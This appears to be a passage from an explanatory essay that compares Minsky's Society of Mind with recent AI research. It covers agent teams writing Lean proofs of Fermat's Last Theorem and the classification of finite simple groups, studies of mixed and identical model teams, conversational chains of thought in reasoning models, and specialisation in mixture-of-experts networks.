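In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it relied on a large body of earlier mathematics that nobody had put into a form a computer could check. Anthropic reports that the agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the language Lean. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to do first.

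Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of what was already finished and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory involved in the work, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used this tree to decide what to prove next. The platform also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse one another's results.

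Prove2Me resembles the blackboard systems of the 1970s but eases two of the problems that limited them. Its map of dependencies makes the next job easier to choose, and Lean gives all the agents a shared, precise language. Minsky thought his much simpler agents would have to work without one.

In October, Axiom Math finished a larger project in 24 days, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The classification lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof, written by some 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the 108-milestone plan they gave the agents at the start.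 During the work they found a flaw in a published argument for one of the main theorems and proved the result another way.

Proofs are easy to divide because an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Suppose theorem C follows from A and B. Once the wording of all three is fixed, one agent can prove A, another can prove B, and a third can prove that A and B imply C. They don't need to discuss their methods, since only the statements have to fit together. In the Minecraft task, by contrast, no agent could usefully start crafting before the blocks were in place.

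How much work agents can do at once depends on the longest chain of results that rely on one another. The journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, gives figures for FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University project that checked part of the same classification. One of its proofs contained 30,298 definitions and theorems, and the longest chain had 458 levels, an average of 66 items per level, so agents had plenty to do in parallel. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks at the same time but made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project. It worked 4.2 times faster than without parallel work.

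Checking is just as important. Lean tests every step, so a faulty proof of theorem A cannot enter the project and undermine the proofs that depend on it. In Kim's study, only another language model checked the financial analysts' work, and nobody checked the independent teams' work. But Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended, so a correct proof of a wrongly worded theorem would pass. Anthropic therefore also checked that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean.

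Anthropic did not test a single agent with the same map and the same budget of about six billion output tokens. If 30 agents worked without a break for 11 days, one agent would have needed about 330 days to do as much. The team saved time, but the project does not show that it used tokens more efficiently than one agent would have. It may have used more tokens, since some of its work was wasted.

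People had also divided up much of the work. The Fermat agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, and Axiom's agents started with a plan. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But it does show that dozens of agents can cooperate for days on a task of this kind, and the early failures suggest that they needed an accurate shared record to do it.

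### Mixed teams and copies of one model

All the Fermat agents came from one model, so the diversity that Minsky considered essential doesn't explain their success. The closest test of his claim with language models is to compare a team of different models with a team of copies of one model.

Copies tend to make the same mistakes. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, who cites Minsky, tested groups of identical small models and found that adding members helped only if their errors were not too similar. Statisticians express this as an effective team size:

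N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports correlations for debating teams of 30. On hard general-knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.886 for copies and 0.735 for a mixture of three model families. The 30 copies were therefore worth about 1.12 independent agents, and the mixed team about 1.34. Mixing did help, but 30 agents were still worth fewer than two.

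Studies disagree about how accurate mixed teams are, partly because they compare these teams with different baselines. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed teams consistently did better than larger teams of copies of one model when both made the same number of calls. But its score for copies was an average over three models, which a mixed team can beat just by including the best of the three.

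*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared mixed teams with copies of their best member, the stricter test, and the mixed teams did worse in six of eight cases. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of a small Qwen model scored 58.8% after debating, while a mixed team of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7%. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points less than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

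In all three model families Kim tested, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak ones, which fits Minsky's picture of Builder.

Debate seems to lose some of the benefit of mixing different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates in 230 mixed teams with votes among separate answers from the same models, and found that debate generally did no better than the vote. Debate did worst in the least varied teams, scoring 2.68 points below the vote in teams of two models plus an extra copy of the stronger one. It matched the vote in teams of four different models. Because both the debates and the votes used mixed models, the result is evidence about debate and not about diversity itself.

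The clearest evidence for Minsky's view comes from sets of tasks where the best model differs from task to task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) tested three models on nine optimisation problems. Claude did best at packing circles into a space, scoring 1.000 against 0.745 for Gemini and 0.519 for GPT-4o. On a problem about sets of numbers and their differences, Gemini scored 0.610 and neither of the others reached 0.3. Each team made up of copies of one model scored zero on at least one problem, but the mixed team never did. These models are now old, and the result is more about reliability across different problems than about the score on any one of them.

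A mixed team also has to recognise which of its answers is right. Imagine that model A is right 70% of the time and model B 50%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 35% of questions and exactly one is right on 50%. If a selector picks the right answer in a share q of those disputed cases, the team scores

0.35 + 0.5q

This is higher than A's 70% only if q is more than 0.7. A perfect selector would raise the score to 85%, while choosing at random would lower it to 60%. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) derives a general threshold of this kind and argues that it explains why some studies favour diversity and others do not. On all 42 tasks in its experiments, having a judge choose one answer worked better than merging the answers.

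Different language models may be too similar to test Minsky's claim properly. They learn from much of the same text and often give the same wrong answers, whereas Minsky had in mind parts as different as See and Grasp. The photograph team of 2023 was closer to this, because some members could interpret images and others could plan questions. The teams that wrote the proofs were also closer, if Lean counts as a member. Lean cannot suggest a theorem or write a sentence, but it reliably detects invalid steps, which language models do poorly.

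## Whether a single trained model contains a society

A single language model can write programs, explain jokes and do mathematics without a partner such as Lean, and its designers gave it no frames, K-lines or censors. This is probably the most serious challenge to Minsky's theory. He thought every method of thinking fails somewhere, so a mind needs many different methods, and managers to choose between them. Language models are some evidence that one method may be enough if applied on a very large scale.

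### The case for one uniform mechanism

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers with the same design. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token's list take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. The adjustable numbers in the layers, called weights, start out random. Training changes them gradually so that the model gets better at predicting the next token of a text.

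Nothing in this design is specific to French, chemistry or chess. Newell also wanted a uniform architecture, but people had to write Soar's starting rules, and Lenat's team entered Cyc's facts by hand. A transformer learns such knowledge from text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in one attempt. It was a *reasoning model*, a language model trained further to write out its working at length, in a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that the model solved the problem without Lean.

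The training is less uniform than the design. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes several stages: predicting text, following instructions, adjusting to people's preferences, and finally reinforcement learning in which a separate program checks the answers. The text also comes from human minds, and if those minds use many mechanisms, a model that imitates their writing may pick up some of the results.

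A more important reply is that a uniform design does not determine what a network contains after training. A new hard disk is also uniform until someone fills it with different programs. Training might likewise turn identical parts into specialised ones that interact. Minsky would then have been wrong that designers must supply the specialists, but he could still be right that intelligence depends on them. Researchers have looked for such specialists in the text that models write and in the networks themselves.

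### Conversations in a chain of thought

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models do better because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. It mentions Minsky's book only briefly, among other theories of inner dialogue.

They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared each with an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, that came from the same base model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in the chains of thought. All four were more common in QwQ-32B than in its counterpart, even after an adjustment for the length of the text:

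| Behaviour | Typical wording | Increase in QwQ-32B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Why…? Because…" | 45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | "Another idea…" | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right…" | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if…" | 34.4 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 34.5 points for questions and answers, 21.3 for shifts of perspective and 19.1 for reconciliation. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning with the objection that a molecule was not benzene. Its counterpart did not correct itself and gave a wrong answer as "a reasonable estimate".

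Kim and colleagues then changed a model's internal state directly, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing. From 32,768 features in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they chose feature 30939, which activates on words such as "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise or realisation. About 66% of its activity occurred in conversational text.

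The test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. As the model wrote each token, the researchers added a multiple of the feature to its activations in one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature

On 1,024 problems, accuracy was 27.1% with the feature unchanged, 54.8% at a strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Strengthening the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours and added almost six checks of the result per problem.

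In a further experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters learned Countdown by reinforcement learning. Its reward was

0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (correct format)

so a correct, properly formatted answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.1, whether or not the working resembled a conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased at all. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the approaches competed instead of combining, which is a little like Minsky's principle of non-compromise.

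Before reinforcement learning, they also trained some models on dialogues between several characters and others on monologues about the same problems with the same correct answers. At step 40, the Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38%, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. For Llama, the scores at step 150 were 40% and 18%.

### Whether the voices are separate

A chain of thought can read like a dialogue even if one process wrote it all, just as a novelist can write an argument between two characters. Some of the behaviours are also hard to tell apart from self-correction. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, but a person working alone might write the same thing after noticing a mistake.

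Gemini also had to decide how many voices each text contained and which words belonged to which voice. Kim and colleagues checked this on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini assigned 82% of the words correctly with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Weighting these results by how often Gemini found each number of voices in the models' texts gives an accuracy of 73%. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often Gemini divides one speaker into several. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, a largely favourable commentary, adds that the researchers did less to validate the personality traits that Gemini assigned to each voice.

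In the steering experiment, the researchers picked feature 30939 by hand from a list of candidates, and strengthening it raised accuracy by 27.7 points. When they strengthened randomly chosen conversational features instead, accuracy was only 4.17 points higher than with random non-conversational ones. Conversation in general therefore seems to help a little, but most of the 27.7-point gain is specific to one feature.

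That feature might help simply by making the model try again. Suppose each attempt at a Countdown problem independently has a 27.1% chance of success, and the model can recognise a correct answer. Two attempts would give a success rate of 1 − 0.729² = 47%, and three would give 61%. The observed 54.8% lies between these figures, so retrying could explain it without a second voice. Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that retrying is not the full explanation, because it attributes less than a quarter of the feature's effect to checking and planning. But that analysis relies on Gemini's counts, and, as *A Closer Look* points out, some unknown process might increase both dialogue and accuracy without one causing the other.

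*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting a response with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently made models backtrack and check more, and that this improved their mathematics. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that were much more active in reasoning than in other text. Depending on the model, layer and data, 45–90% of these features also responded when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning. They tested 248 of the remaining features more closely, and none reliably tracked reasoning. The study did not include feature 30939, and reasoning could still be spread across many features, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a single feature turns inner debate on or off.

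Kambhampati and colleagues object to interpreting the text as a record of thought. They argue that when a model writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in its context, so the word is not evidence of a sudden realisation. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce performance on a formal reasoning task. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise concludes that these tokens help the model but need not mean anything to a reader. But the results come mostly from small models and artificial tasks. Bubeck said that some well-known criticisms of reasoning models no longer apply to recent ones.

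Kambhampati and colleagues also mention a saying attributed to Minsky, that intelligence means moving the test part of "generate and test" into the generate part. Reinforcement learning with a checker does roughly this. The model proposes answers, a program tests them, and training makes the model more likely to propose answers that pass. On this account, a reasoning model is more like a mind that has acquired good censors than a group of debaters.

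The experiment with dialogues and monologues is the best evidence that conversation itself helps, because both groups of models learned from the same problems and answers. But a dialogue probably also contains more wrong turns and corrections than a monologue, so the benefit may come from examples of recovering from mistakes. Dialogue also made Qwen learn faster but hardly changed its final accuracy. The Qwen models trained on dialogues and on monologues finished with almost the same accuracy, and the one trained on neither eventually caught up.

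### An independent search for inner roles

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for roles in a model's activations instead of relying on its text. They defined eight roles, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. To find the planner, they prompted the model to respond like a strategic planner, then told it not to plan. They subtracted the average activations without planning from those with planning, which gave a direction in the space of activations. At every step of a later answer, they measured how far the model's activations pointed in each of the eight directions.

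On average, the role of interpreting the question was strongest at the start and that of settling on an answer at the end, which is some evidence that different activity dominates at different stages. But the roles were not very separate. The eight directions amounted to between 1.9 and 3.7 dimensions, whereas eight equally important, independent directions would have amounted to eight. In two of the four models, predicting the role expressed in each paragraph from the activations worked less well than assuming the most common roles. The eight directions could help predict whether an answer was correct, but eight random directions did about as well.

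Steering the models towards useful roles at particular moments raised accuracy by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models and lowered it by 14.5 in the fourth. With 504 questions per model and no significance tests, the smaller gains may be due to chance. Herrmann and colleagues state that their measurements do not imply "discrete agents or voices". Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

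Even if the voices were separate, they would not be agents in Minsky's sense. Gemini's descriptions of the voices include a sceptical verifier and a creative writer with an outgoing personality. Such characters are more like the "sub-persons" in Minsky and Papert's abandoned 1976 draft than like Minsky's agents Grasp and See.

### Networks with built-in experts

Many large language models also contain parts that their designers call experts. This design, called a *mixture of experts*, dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network that set how much each one contributed. The small networks learned to handle different parts of a vowel-recognition task. The design resembles Minsky's society, but it came from research on training neural networks.

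In a language model, a mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, typically between 8 and 128. Its output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where x is the list of numbers for the current token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight given to that expert, called its gate. A small component called the router gives each expert a score hᵢ and converts the scores into gates:

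gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ)

The layer uses only the few experts with the highest gates and sets the other gates to zero. For example, four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have gates of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer uses two experts, its output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x), and the other two are not run. The router selects experts separately for each token in each such layer. A model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only a small share of them, often 2–15%, on any one token.

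Training assigns credit through the same formula. Each expert's correction is proportional to its gate, so the first expert receives 0.64 of the correction and an unused expert receives none. SNARC also changed only the units that had been active, but it strengthened whatever they had done, while this training method calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error.

An expert that happens to do well on some tokens receives more of them and improves further. If nothing prevents this, a few experts end up processing all the tokens. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use, called a load-balancing loss.

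### What the experts specialise in

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that experts often have narrow jobs rather than covering whole fields such as medicine or law. One makes closing brackets more likely in LaTeX, a language for formatting documents. Another completes parts of chemical names, and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A language model described each expert from the 20 passages in which that expert contributed most, and a separate check confirmed that most descriptions fitted new examples.

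Herbst and colleagues then tested 30 experts on sentences written to match each expert's description. The matching expert was usually among the eight that most promoted the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose that expert at all in 80% of cases. The researchers conclude that language models are more like "modular toolboxes" than single encyclopedias.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion in *RouterInterp*, partly from the same model. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped the features by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have had all 20 in one group, and a random assignment would have spread them over about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 groups in one model and 11.3 in another. An expert therefore seems to have many mostly unrelated jobs, though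 they have slightly more in common than chance would produce.

Both findings could be correct. The passages in which an expert contributes most may show its main job but not its lesser ones. Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert ends up with unrelated jobs. Topics that rarely occur in the same text can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing also spreads the tokens of each text over many experts, which makes it less likely that one expert handles a whole subject.

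In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) doubt that specialisation originates in the experts. The router's scores are a linear function of the numbers that represent a token, so the router must send tokens with similar numbers to similar experts. The specialisation therefore comes from how the whole network represents text. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their choices of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

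The experts' work also overlaps. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the directions that experts cover in six models and found that the differences between experts were about as large as the variation within a single expert. By that measure, at least, the experts are not cleanly divided into modules. The router's choices were still not arbitrary, since with the rest of the context held fixed, the later experts it chose suited the token better than comparable alternatives.

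Modules are clearer when engineers design for them. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used extremely simple experts and found that 15% specialised in a single concept, such as time, money or emotion. Changing these experts changed the model's output in the expected direction. But in related work by the same researchers, five quite different ways of organising the routing produced equally good language models. This fits poorly with Minsky's view that the connections between agents matter a great deal.

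Herbst and colleagues also compared experts with ordinary feed-forward networks. Individual units in experts were easier to match to a single concept, and this advantage grew as models used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Some of the modularity therefore comes from the designer's decision to divide the layer and use only a few parts at a time, rather than from training alone.

### How experts differ from Minsky agents

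Training adjusts all the weights in a mixture of experts to reduce one overall error, apart from small additions such as the load-balancing loss. An expert has no aim of its own, so nothing in the model corresponds to the conflict between Builder and Wrecker. The layer adds its experts' outputs. Minsky rejected averaging as a way to settle conflicts, but his objection doesn't apply here because the outputs are contributions to one calculation, not rival plans.

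The experts in a layer generally have the same design and differ only in their weights. They therefore differ in knowledge, but Minsky also wanted agencies to differ in method, with some using frames, others scripts, and others comparing quantities. Experts are also not simple in his sense. Each one in OLMoE, a fairly small model that both Herbst's and Lasy's teams studied, has about six million weights. A label such as "closes brackets" describes when an expert is useful, but not how its weights work.

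Unlike Minsky's agencies, the parts of a trained model also share a common code, which they can use because they learned it together. Every layer reads the same running list of numbers for a token and adds its own result to it, so the list works much like a blackboard.
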